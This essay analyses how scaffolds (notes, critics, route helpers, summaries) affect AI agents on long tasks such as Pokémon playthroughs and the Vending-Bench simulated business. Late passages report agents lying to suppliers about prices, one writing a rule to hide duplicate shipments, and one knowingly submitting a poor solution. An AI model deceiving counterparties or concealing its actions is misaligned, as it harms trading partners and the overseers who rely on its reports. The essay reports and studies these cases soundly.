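It can be hard to tell when an agent running a shop stopped doing useful work, because goods already on the shelves keep selling. Progress is easier to date in a long video game. In *Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Blue*, two nearly identical games from the 1990s, the player explores towns and caves, trains creatures to fight, and earns a badge for beating each of eight gym leaders. After the eighth badge, the player goes through a cave called Victory Road and fights a last series of battles. Players can't earn badges by waiting, so the dates of the badges show when progress slowed or stopped.

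Most actions in Pokémon are simple, such as walking, talking and choosing from menus. The difficulty is following a plan through tens of thousands of them. For example, small trees block some paths. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, lists what an agent must do to remove one: obtain the item that teaches the right move, catch a creature that can learn it, add the creature to the team, and teach it the move. Each step can take many actions. An average person finishes Pokémon Red in about 26 hours, according to a 2026 update in the online thread *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue*.

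The game is also forgiving. An agent can't go bankrupt, and if all its creatures faint, it loses half its money and continues from the nearest Pokémon Center. It can therefore circle one building for weeks and then carry on, which counts here as a long stall, not a breakdown. If the developer resets the game while the agent is stuck, the run is censored.

### The parts of a playing scaffold

David Hershey of Anthropic started Claude Plays Pokémon, the first of the well-known projects. Joel Zhang, a developer with no connection to Google, started Gemini Plays Pokémon in March 2025, and it gives the agent much more help. The table lists the parts of Zhang's scaffold as *Gemini 2.5* describes them, and the kind of help each could provide.

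| Part | How it works | What it can help with |
|---|---|---|
| Game state as text | A program reads data from the game's memory and adds it to the screenshot | Seeing |
| Explored map | Each explored tile stays on a text map, with its type and a count of visits | Seeing, remembering, exploring |
| Goal list | The agent keeps three main goals, plus plans for exploration, its team and emergencies | Persisting |
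| Summaries | Every 100 turns, a summary replaces the list of actions; every 1,000 turns, the agent condenses the summaries again | Remembering |
| Critic | Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini reads the same context and looks for mistakes | Noticing errors |
| Route helper | Another copy of Gemini works out a path and checks it against the map | Navigating |
| Puzzle helper | Another copy works out how to push boulders onto switches | Solving spatial puzzles |

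Claude Plays Pokémon relies more on one or several knowledge files, where the agent writes down whatever it selects. Its scaffold also marks which tiles the agent can walk on and finds short routes.

The explored map is the hardest part to classify because it helps with both perception and memory. It records the type of each tile, so the agent can tell where the walls are, which the models of 2025 often couldn't see on the screen. It also records which tiles the agent has visited and how often, so the agent can tell where it has been and when it is going in circles. If an agent escapes from a maze after the agent's builder adds such a map, the escape alone doesn't show whether the agent had been failing to see the walls or forgetting where it had been.

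### The public runs

Julian Bradshaw has compared these projects in posts since 2025, some of them written by an anonymous friend. The table combines figures from those posts, *Gemini 2.5* and *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026). The result for Gemini 3 Pro comes from Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with "Operation Zombie Phoenix"*.

| Model and game | Main additions | Furthest point | Steps or time | Human changes during the run |
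|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, Red | Walkable tiles, route finder, notes | Team Rocket Hideout and the fourth gym | about 215,000 actions into one run in 2025 | Nothing substantial |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue, first run | All the parts in the previous table by the end | Finished | 106,505 steps, 813 hours | Many |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue, second run | The same parts, fixed from the start | Finished | 406.5 hours | None |
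| GPT-5, Red | Minimap, goal list, notepad | Finished | 6,470 steps | Not known |
| GPT-5.1, Crystal | Minimap, prompts to explore | Finished | 9,454 steps, 108 hours | Not known |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Crystal | A version of Joel Zhang's scaffold | Finished, with 16 badges | Not known | Not known |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Red | Walkable tiles, notes | Eight badges, then stuck in Victory Road | 230,000 steps | Not known |
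| Claude Opus 4.6, Red | Much the same | Stuck in Victory Road | about 30,000 steps to get there, then months | Not known |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Red | Notes, zoom tool, stored screenshots | Finished in May 2026 | 325 hours | Not known |
| GPT-5.5, FireRed | Extensive help | Finished | about 51 hours | Not known |
| Claude Fable, FireRed | Screen images only | Finished | just over 50 hours | Not known |

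The games are not fully comparable, since Crystal is longer, with 16 badges, and FireRed is a remake of Red. Step counts are even less comparable. Karten and colleagues point out that the projects count "steps", "actions" and "turns" without a shared definition. Opus 4.7 could also send more button presses in one step than earlier Claude models, which lowers its step count even if it presses just as many buttons. Run time in hours depends on how quickly a model replies.

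Models also know these games from their training data. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, a post from May 2026, attributes part of Gemini's early lead to its having memorised that the way out of one city goes past a tree on the east side, so that part of the lead did not come from the map or the summaries.

### False goals in the agent's own summaries

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts more than a million tokens, so Joel Zhang could have let the history grow for a long time. But *Gemini 2.5* reports that when the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google's researchers call this observation anecdotal, but it agrees with the results from Vending-Bench and EcoGym in which agents with more history in view did worse. One possible reason is that a model can be good at finding an old fact in a long text and still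 tend to copy what the text mostly contains.

Regular summaries remove the long list of old actions, but they can preserve a false belief. In Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In FireRed, the guard wants Tea, an item that doesn't exist in Blue. Gemini mixed up the two games and spent many hours looking for the Tea or trying to hand it over.

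*Gemini 2.5* calls the worst cases "context poisoning". A false statement enters the goal list and the summary, the agent reads it in both places, and each new summary may repeat it. After 100 turns, the actions that might have contradicted it are no longer in the agent's context. In one case, the agent hoped that entering and leaving a house would make a guard move. In others, it deliberately let all its Pokémon faint to return to a Pokémon Center.

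The critic did not reliably correct such errors, and some of the false goals came from the critic. It ran on the same model as the agent it was checking, as Seymour Cash did in Anthropic's shop, and it also read the same context as the agent.

For the second run, Joel Zhang told the agent to play as someone new to the game and to ignore what it thought it knew about events and item locations. The agent then avoided several of the earlier confusions. The instruction may also have kept it from using some useful knowledge, and *Gemini 2.5* suggests that this slowed it down in a few important places.

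When its creatures were low on health, the agent also sometimes stopped using the route helper for stretches of play and repeatedly wrote that it had to heal or escape. Viewers saw this often enough to recognise it as it happened. A builder could have the scaffold call the route helper automatically after several failed moves, so that its use wouldn't depend on the agent's state.

### What Claude wrote in its files

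*Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 took notes diligently but rarely read them, while Opus 4.5 both took notes and read them. Opus 4.5's better files contained instructions it could follow later, such as the route to a place it had already reached, so it could repeat the trip without searching again.

The notes helped Opus 4.5 in the Safari Zone, where the player has a limited number of steps per visit. The model searched the area systematically and got through in about 8,000 reasoning steps, but it left behind an item it would later need for moving boulders. When it realised the mistake much later, it used its stored notes to get back to the item quickly. According to *Claude Plays Pokémon: Opus 4.5 follow-up*, many earlier models could not have recovered from this.

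A wrong note could stop progress for days. The clearest example is the mansion on Cinnabar Island, where switches open some barriers and close others. Opus 4.5 couldn't work out which switch did what, kept recording wrong conclusions in its files, and spent 112,000 steps in the building. Karten and colleagues similarly found that Claude models in general followed false information for a long time once it had entered the context.

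Agents can also delete useful notes. In Victory Road, the player has to push boulders onto switches that look like slightly unusual floor tiles. A commenter on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* recalls that Opus 4.6 once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped it with the next puzzles, but then deleted the note while tidying its files. A scaffold could prevent this loss by keeping old versions of each file, as the coding agents described earlier do with their code.

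One team's agent in the competition behind *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Deepest, took the opposite approach. It could store important information, but its scaffold discarded anything older than ten conversation turns to keep stale notes from building up. Deepest reached the first badge of *Pokémon Emerald* in 649 actions, the fewest of any team that got there. It also had a written guide for each stage, so it didn't need its own notes to know what came next. Over a full game, the ten-turn limit would have erased the directions Opus 4.5 used to return to the Safari Zone.

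### Removing and adding parts in one run

Nobody has repeatedly run agents through the whole game with and without each part of the setup, because a run takes weeks and many millions of tokens. But several changes made during or between runs come close to an ablation.

In the most informative test, Joel Zhang took away all the screen images during one stretch of the game and left the agent with only the text. It played about as well as before. Most of the agent's useful information about its surroundings must therefore have come from the text the scaffold supplied. The test does not show whether memory helped, since the map, goals and summaries stayed in place.

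In another change, Joel Zhang gave Gemini the puzzle helper after it had solved two of the four boulder puzzles in Victory Road on its own but made slow progress on the other two. Gemini then finished the game. The helper was another copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, not a stronger model, with a prompt that explained how boulders move and how to check a solution. It may have helped because it worked on one puzzle without the rest of the game in its context. *Gemini 2.5* notes that the agent's route helper could solve in one attempt a maze that trapped the main agent, as long as the context was not too long. But Gemini had already solved two boulder puzzles alone, so it might have solved the others with more time.

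The second Gemini run took half as long as the first and needed 5 attempts at the Safari Zone, down from 17. The finished scaffold may explain the improvement, but Joel Zhang had also moved to a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the first run included time spent with unfinished tools. On the project's information page, Gemini Plays Pokemon (2025), he described the second run as the first uninterrupted test of all the improvements together, so it can't show the effect of any one of them.

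Bradshaw's *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* shows how misleading a comparison between projects can be. At the time, Gemini had got further in about 68,000 actions than Claude had in about 215,000. But Gemini received detailed text labels and a text map, while Claude saw a plainer screen, and Joel Zhang was still changing Gemini's scaffold as it played. In *Research Notes*, a friend of Bradshaw's started from Hershey's basic code, tried Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on it, and became convinced that results depend heavily on the scaffold and its tools.

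Later setups removed some aids and added others. By early 2026, a Gemini agent had finished Blue without the map, the ready-made helpers or the prepared data on walkable tiles, though it could still write its own programs to find routes. Hershey removed Claude's critic, its hints about the graphics and some general advice, but added the zoom tool and stored screenshots for Opus 4.7. These runs show that newer models can finish without some of the old help, but not that the help was useless to the older models.

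A shorter test is possible because the software that runs these games can save their exact state at any moment. A builder could save the game at the entrance to Victory Road, then start ten runs from there with the puzzle helper and ten without. The builder could also separate the two uses of a map by giving some runs a description of only the tiles on the current screen and others a record of every tile the agent has explored.

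### The first gym under several scaffolds

Karten and colleagues ran a shorter and better controlled comparison. Their agents play *Pokémon Emerald* up to the first gym leader, with 15 milestones on the way. The game doesn't pause while the model thinks, so slow decisions lengthen the run. Average human players took 1 hour 22 minutes, and the best took 18 minutes.

Without a scaffold, the models completed effectively none of the route. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. With Karten and colleagues' scaffold, Gemini 3 Flash finished in an average of 2 hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also finished, but its runs took about 6 to 21 hours.

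Karten and colleagues also tried the programming agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They report that these agents did not stay coherent over the thousands of decisions the route requires, though the same models succeeded with the Pokémon scaffold. The coding agents often misjudged their progress and what to do next.

The coding agents also received the map and the team's condition as text, and they had a tool that found routes. A lack of help with seeing and walking therefore can't easily explain their trouble. What they lacked was mostly help with remembering and persisting:

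- a knowledge store for places, people and items the agent had found
- three separate lists of objectives, for the story, for training and for goals the agent sets itself
- a helper that checks whether an objective is really complete
- a helper that works out why the agent is stuck

This is the best evidence from Pokémon that such parts matter in their own right. But Karten and colleagues added them all at once, and the coding agents came with instructions written for other tasks, so we can't tell how much each part contributed.

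Unlike Gemini's critic, the helper for stuck agents compares the agent's beliefs with the game's real map data, which the playing agent may have misread. More information was not always better, though. When Karten and colleagues let an agent consult Pokémon wikis, the agent sometimes found contradictory advice or applied tips for a different version of the game, so they left wikis out.

Six of the competition's 22 teams completed the route. The winner, Heatz, finished in 40 minutes and avoided the problem of keeping a language model on course. A language model split the route into small goals and wrote a program for each, along with a test for whether the goal had been reached. Heatz then trained small neural networks to imitate and improve on those programs. During play, ordinary code chose the next goal, so the agent couldn't forget its goal or declare it finished too early. The second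 team trained its agent by trial and error and gave it a list of 38 yes-or-no entries recording which milestones and places it had reached. The team found that this list made the agent much steadier. Both designs depend on knowing the route in advance, which usually isn't possible in tasks such as running a shop.

### Testing sight and memory separately

Smaller games allow the ablations that full Pokémon runs lack. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) adds a perception module, which describes the game in text, and a memory module, which stores past moves and reflections on them. Researchers can switch each module on or off.

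The perception module helped most in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle much like the boulder puzzles in Victory Road. The memory module helped most in 2048, where the player merges numbered tiles over many moves. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) reports the same pattern, with perception also helping in Tetris and memory in Candy Crush. Memory raised the average score and made results vary less from game to game. Both studies used paired tests, which compare each model with itself, and found that the support as a whole improved scores by more than chance would explain.

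These results support treating sight and memory as separate problems. However, in *lmgame-Bench*, o3, then one of the strongest models available, wrote the reflections in the memory module. A weaker player using the module gets o3's advice along with a record of its own past, so some of the gain may come from the advice. The games are also too short to show whether a stored mistake would keep an agent stuck for weeks.

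Text descriptions helped less in games with detailed graphics, such as Super Mario Bros. There the module relied on o3 to describe the picture, whereas in Sokoban it could read the positions from the game's own data. Joel Zhang's scaffold also read the game's memory, which may be one reason its text could replace the screen so well.

### Agents that build their own scaffold

Joel Zhang decided that Gemini 2.5 Pro needed route and puzzle helpers, and the model wrote most of the prompts for them. Later agents did more of this work themselves. The GPT agent built its own minimap, and newer versions of the Gemini agent wrote their own tools.

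Two studies have the agent do all the work of improving its own scaffold, though neither uses Pokémon. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a model reads records of its own failures and proposes a small change to its scaffold. The change stays only if the model then does at least as well on a set of test tasks, including some it hasn't seen. Pass rates rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. In one example, the original agent stopped without writing the requested answer file, and the revised one wrote the file and checked it. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) sets fewer limits. The agent starts with a minimal scaffold and can rewrite any part of it, including the code it is running on while it makes the changes.

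Both methods depend on repeating tasks and comparing results, which an agent can't do in the middle of one long game. If it deletes its critic and then gets stuck, it has only one case to learn from. Saved games would help too, because the agent could replay the same cave with the old scaffold and the new one.

### What ended each stall

The table lists the main stalls in the Claude and Gemini runs.

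| Agent and place | Length of the stall | What came before the way out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, last two boulder puzzles in Victory Road | Not known | Joel Zhang added the puzzle helper |
| Claude models before Opus 4.5, Team Rocket Hideout | Months | A newer model and small scaffold changes |
| Claude models before Opus 4.5, fourth gym | Months | A newer model |
| Claude Opus 4.5, fourth gym | about 8,000 steps | The agent left and came back later |
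| Claude Opus 4.5, Silph Co. | just over 50,000 steps | The agent happened to pick up the key |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Cinnabar Mansion | 112,000 steps | The agent kept searching |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Victory Road | Weeks for 4.5, months for 4.6 | A newer model and new tools |

Only the first stall ended after the scaffold changed while the model stayed the same. At the Team Rocket Hideout, where arrows on the floor send the player sliding, Hershey had marked the arrows as obstacles and made the program wait for the player to stop moving before taking a screenshot. According to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, this made the maze easier but not trivial. Opus 4.5 still spent 9,000 steps at one spot, mostly without noticing the arrows beside it.

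Three stalls ended without any known change to the model or the scaffold. In one, Opus 4.5 walked in circles at the fourth gym for about four days, trying to get through walls and even to cut through the roof. It left to do something else, returned more than 13,000 steps later, and found the right tree almost at once. By then its context probably no longer contained the failed attempts, which may have helped it in the same way that clearing the context helped search agents.

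In the Silph Co. office building, the agent needed a key card that lay on the floor, but it treated items on the ground as worthless. It searched the same floors for weeks, then picked up the card on one visit for no clear reason. Silph Co. and the mansion together took about 70% of the agent's 230,000 steps. A developer who had added a notes tool in the final week would probably have credited the tool with the agent's progress.

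Opus 4.7 gave up on obstacles sooner. This helped inside a puzzle, where it tried a new approach, but it also left caves it could have finished and wasted time travelling between them. Persistence and flexibility both had mixed results, so neither "keep trying" nor "try something else" is a good instruction for a whole run.

Victory Road is the hardest case to explain. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* attributes Opus 4.7's success mainly to better vision. The model could see the switches without the zoom tool that Hershey had apparently added for this purpose, and the post doesn't consider the stored screenshots decisive. The commenter who remembered the deleted note disagrees, saying that Opus 4.6 could already see the odd tile but failed in reasoning and visual memory, dismissing the tile as decoration or an item.

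Opus 4.7 was also lucky to have thrown away the item that teaches a creature to dig out of caves. Earlier Claude models had dug their way out when they were stuck, which reset the puzzles each time. A change to the scaffold also let Opus 4.7 press a button several times in one step during menus, so random fights took up less of its context. As far as Bradshaw's friend knows, nobody has run Opus 4.6 with the new scaffold, which would be the simplest way to find out whether the model or its tools got Claude through the cave.

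## How much of the gain comes from a better model

Running Claude Opus 4.6 with the newer Pokémon scaffold would change the scaffold while keeping the model the same. Benchmark leaderboards instead give every new model the same task and tools, so they show how much an agent improves from a better model alone.

### A year of vending with the same tools

Andon Labs has kept such a leaderboard since it released Vending-Bench 2 in November 2025. The agent runs much the same business as in the original Vending-Bench, but for a simulated year unless it goes bankrupt. The score is now the bank balance at the end, so unsold stock doesn't count. Andon Labs also gave the agents better note-taking and a reminder system. The scaffold trims the history at 69,000 tokens, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. That limit is about a thousandth of the tokens a model writes during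 a run.

The business is harder to run than before. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change the deal after agreeing to it, and even honest ones bargain. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers close down, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

At the benchmark's release, Gemini 3 Pro had the best average balance, $5,478. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515. In mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon was first with $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The best score tripled in a year. Gemini 4 Carbon's $969 lead over GPT-6 Astra is smaller than the $1,074 margin Andon Labs gives for Astra's average, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

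If the tools and the trimming limit stayed the same all year, neither a better notes tool nor a larger context window can explain the rise. Andon Labs observes that the leading models use their tools at a consistent rate all year, with no sign of getting worse. An agent could keep up that rate with pointless calls, but it would be unlikely to reach the top of the leaderboard that way. In the original Vending-Bench, every model's sales stopped within about three months on average. This is the best evidence from a simulated business that a better model can delay breakdown by itself, although the comparison with 2025 is rough because the benchmark changed.

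Epoch AI cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, almost four times the best agent's balance. That agent worked steadily for all twelve months, so the gap probably comes more from weak business skill than from an inability to stay coherent.

### What a higher score includes

Andon Labs says the leading models are also good at getting good prices, by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. This skill raises the benchmark score as much as coherence does, and one can improve without the other. The table compares successive models from the same families, using the leaderboard, the figures from 新智元, and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

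| Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, $9,619 | GPT-6 Sol, $14,428 | +$4,809 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, $5,422 | Claude Fable 5.2, $9,628 | +$4,206 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, $8,018 | Claude Opus 4.7, $10,937 | +$2,919 |
| Grok 4.6, $9,047 | Grok 4.7, $10,537 | +$1,490 |
| GLM-5.2, $8,314 | GLM-5.3, $8,164 | −$150 |
| Claude Opus 5, $11,182 | Claude Opus 5.5, $9,235 | −$1,947 |

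Most averages come from five or six runs, so the smaller changes could be due to chance. But Andon Labs has seen other newer models do worse. In a 2026 talk, Petersson said that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 both scored below Opus 4.7, which made the team suspect a fault in the benchmark. Petersson linked the Opus 4.8 result to Anthropic's report that it had removed training meant to develop business skills. If that is the reason, the score fell without the model becoming less coherent.

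Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in November, and only some of its problems involved memory. It suspected that it was in a test, even recalled details from the benchmark's paper, and took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap. 新智元 reports that it placed small orders, bargained weakly and paid 40% more for the same goods, and that its memory could not keep up either. If a can sells for $2.50, paying $1.40 for it instead of $1.00 cuts the profit by more than a quarter, even if the agent never forgets an order.

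Some agents also got better prices by lying. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that it had paid its previous distributor those lower amounts. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes, so the notes tool can preserve dishonest rules as well as useful ones. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in view or clearly invented the number, because models "misremember prices all the time". The newest models evidently still forget.

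Every model on the leaderboard has the notes, so the scores can't show what the notes contribute. In the table below, the first row is real and the other two are invented.

| | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| With notes | $5,478 | $15,515 |
| Without notes, if better models need them less | $3,500 | $15,000 |
| Without notes, if better models use them better | $3,500 | $9,000 |

The notes add about $2,000 to Gemini 3 Pro's score in both invented cases. They add about $500 to GPT-6 Astra's score in one case and $6,500 in the other. The leaderboard would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require running the models without the notes.

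### Changing the scaffold under the same model

Researchers have often compared scaffolds, though mostly on tasks that take minutes or hours. METR (2026) tested whether commercial coding agents do better than the general scaffolds it uses to measure time horizons. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, the plain loop. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, where one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The two commercial agents have much more elaborate prompts than the general scaffolds, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks. The makers of Claude Code and Codex also optimised them for these families of models.

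Neither commercial agent was clearly better than the agent METR compared it with. METR repeatedly resampled its results at random and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result. Earlier tests with other Claude and GPT models had not shown major improvements either.

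The scaffolds did affect how the agents failed. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its run by offering to do more work, although there was no user to reply. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realised at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR suspects that the model is reluctant to untick an item on its to-do list, so a list that helps an agent follow its plan could also stop it from abandoning a bad one.

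METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively, while its tasks have no user. It also says that prompting the agent not to give up early might help a little. Its test compares one complete scaffold with another, so it doesn't show what would happen to a shop agent that lost its notes after three months.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found something similar with two models. Pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, but the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each scaffold also had its own typical failures, which were the same with both models. Agents in Goose mostly failed in their reasoning, agents in OpenHands-SDK failed at checking their work or ran out of turns, and agents in OpenCode fell into idle loops or ran out of time. A developer who switches from OpenCode to Goose may get rid of the idle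 loops but still solve about as many tasks, with a very different number of tokens per solved task.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports larger effects. GAIA is a set of questions that an agent answers by searching the web, reading files and running code. Starace gave five models three attempts at each of 139 questions under three scaffolds: ReAct; a team with a planner, an actor and a rater; and a planner followed by an executor. Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that the choice of scaffold would matter less for stronger models.

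On the easier questions, this looked roughly right. The best scaffold beat the worst by 23 points for the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and by 4 to 13 points for the three strongest models. On the harder questions, the gaps were 20 points for Haiku, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.5. When Starace left out the runs spoiled by a software fault, the gap for Opus 4.7 rose to 28 points, the largest in the study. ReAct used a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of these gaps. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning, so the results may not apply to agents that use it.

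### The case that scaffolds matter less as models improve

The clearest figures in favour of this view come from programming. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in six scaffolds, where it solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of tasks. Results for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 in three scaffolds varied less, from 73.2% to 77.6%. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 in a single scaffold added 24 points, more than the spread between scaffolds for either generation.

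The gap narrowed partly because scores near the top have less room to differ. The best scaffold eliminated 30% of the worst one's failures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 of 66.4 points) and 16% for the Opus models (4.4 of 26.8 points). On that measure, the advantage roughly halved, while in points it shrank by almost four fifths. The newer comparison also omits the weakest scaffolds from the older one.

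There are good reasons to expect the gains from memory tools and added structure to shrink somewhat as models improve. Developers now train models on many kinds of tools and prompts. The report on *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) tests one model in several scaffolds, finds that its abilities transfer well between them, and attributes this to varied training. Models are also better at finding facts in long texts. On a test that hides eight facts in up to a million tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 96% to 100% even in the longest texts, according to the programmer Simon Willison. An agent that can find Monday's order in its own history has less need for a note about it, as long as the history fits in its context window. In Pokémon, recent models have finished whole games with far less help than Gemini 2.5 Pro needed.

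In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) found that supplied procedures still helped strong models, although Rodionov began from the idea that such models might soon build their own. The agents played games whose rules they had to discover. A scaffold designed for those games gave the agent no extra facts about the rules, but it scored higher than a general one, even with GPT-5.6 Sol. The general agent's instructions already explained when to restart after losing, yet having a program do the restarting closed about 34% to 60% of the gap. This fits the results on required checks, where agents did not always apply the right rule even when they had it in view. The higher scores took more tokens, and Rodionov does not separate the effect of the procedures from the effect of extra computation.

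### The case that better models get more from their memory

A weak model may write useless notes or ignore good ones, so a memory tool could help more as models improve. Some of the strongest evidence is in Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), which compares three Claude models on BrowseComp, the set of hard web searches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of its compaction budget. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 rose to 68% and Opus 4.6 to 84%. Some of the difference must come from the newer models being better at searching. But only the newer models gained from a larger compaction budget, which suggests they got better at choosing what to keep.

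Anthropic also compared the files that two models had written after 14,000 steps of Pokémon. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had reached only the second town and had written 31 files, two of them with almost the same facts about caterpillar Pokémon. Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten files sorted into folders. One file listed lessons from its failures, such as trying every entrance to a maze of spinning tiles. Better notes probably helped, but Opus 4.6 is also better at planning, so the badges alone don't show how much the notes contributed. Even with good notes, the same model spent months in Victory Road.

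Rodionov offers a cleaner test by measuring how earlier experience affects each model. Agents either worked through seven tutorial mazes before a harder one or went straight to the harder one. The tutorials made the older model, GPT-5.5, do worse at both levels of reasoning effort. They helped the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at the lower of its two levels and had small, mixed effects at the higher one.

Whether the benefit grows with a better model can also depend on whether one measures it in profit or as a percentage. In the EcoGym vending business described earlier, adding memory raised average earnings by about 4,600 for Gemini 3 Pro, the stronger model, and by about 3,100 for Gemini 3 Flash. Compared with what each model earned without the added memory, that was a 41% gain for Pro and a 55% gain for Flash. In MerchantBench, the benefit of the richer scaffold varied widely between models and did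 not simply rise or fall with their ability.

These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate additions that correct a model's habits from those that supply missing information. Context resets made up for a bad habit of Sonnet 4.5 and became useless with a newer model that lacked it. A note about Monday's drinks order supplies a fact that the scaffold has removed. No model can work out from Friday's text alone that 48 cans of cola are on their way. It has to find that out from a note, a record or its inbox, which a better model is more likely to check.

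### Removing one addition after each upgrade

After switching to a new model, a builder can run the full scaffold, then remove one addition at a time and check whether the old breakdown returns. If it doesn't, the builder can probably leave that addition out.

Anthropic's engineers removed some of the structure around their application-building agent when they moved it from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. They dropped the rule to build one feature at a time but kept the planner, because without it the coding agent started work immediately and built a less complete application. They also kept the evaluator, a second agent that tries out the program, but had it check once at the end instead of after every feature. They found that the evaluator was no longer needed for work that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but still helped with the hardest parts. In a music program the agent built, for example,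 the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound.

Upgrading the model can also create a need for new workarounds. When the coding company Cognition adopted Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model showed "context anxiety", acting as if it were short of room even when plenty of the window was left. Fortune (2025) reports that Cognition turned on the million-token window but let the agent use only 200,000 tokens of it. With that much spare room, the model behaved normally. Builders therefore have reason to check the first runs with a new model for causes of failure that the old one never showed.

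Removing parts one at a time can miss additions that back each other up. If the drinks order is in both the agent's notes and a table of open orders, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both would bring back the double orders. The builder should finish by comparing the slimmed-down scaffold with the full one, including in difficult weeks, such as when a supplier closes. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) describes an optimised scaffold that raised the average success rate but left the agent less able to solve harder problems.

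The main obstacle is cost. Andon Labs puts the cost of a one-year run of Vending-Bench 2 at $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. Testing the full scaffold and four versions with parts removed would take 135 runs, using the earlier example's 27 runs per condition. That would cost about $14,000 with GPT-6 Sol and $109,000 with Astra.

Replaying a single decision is much cheaper. Petersson described how Andon Labs turns moments from its real businesses into repeatable simulations. After an agent running a radio station played a listener's request for a Nazi marching song, Andon Labs put the same request to four models 25 times each. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never. A shop's builder could do the same with the Friday morning when the old agent ordered its drinks twice, running the new model 25 times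 with its notes and 25 times without. This would show whether that mistake comes back, but not whether the agent slowly gets worse over several months.

Additions that limit what an agent may do should be judged by more than their effect on scores. Anthropic suggests asking a person to confirm actions that are hard to reverse. This step may never improve a score, but it can still be worth keeping with a more capable model. For example, GPT-6 Sol earned one and a half times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was also the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.
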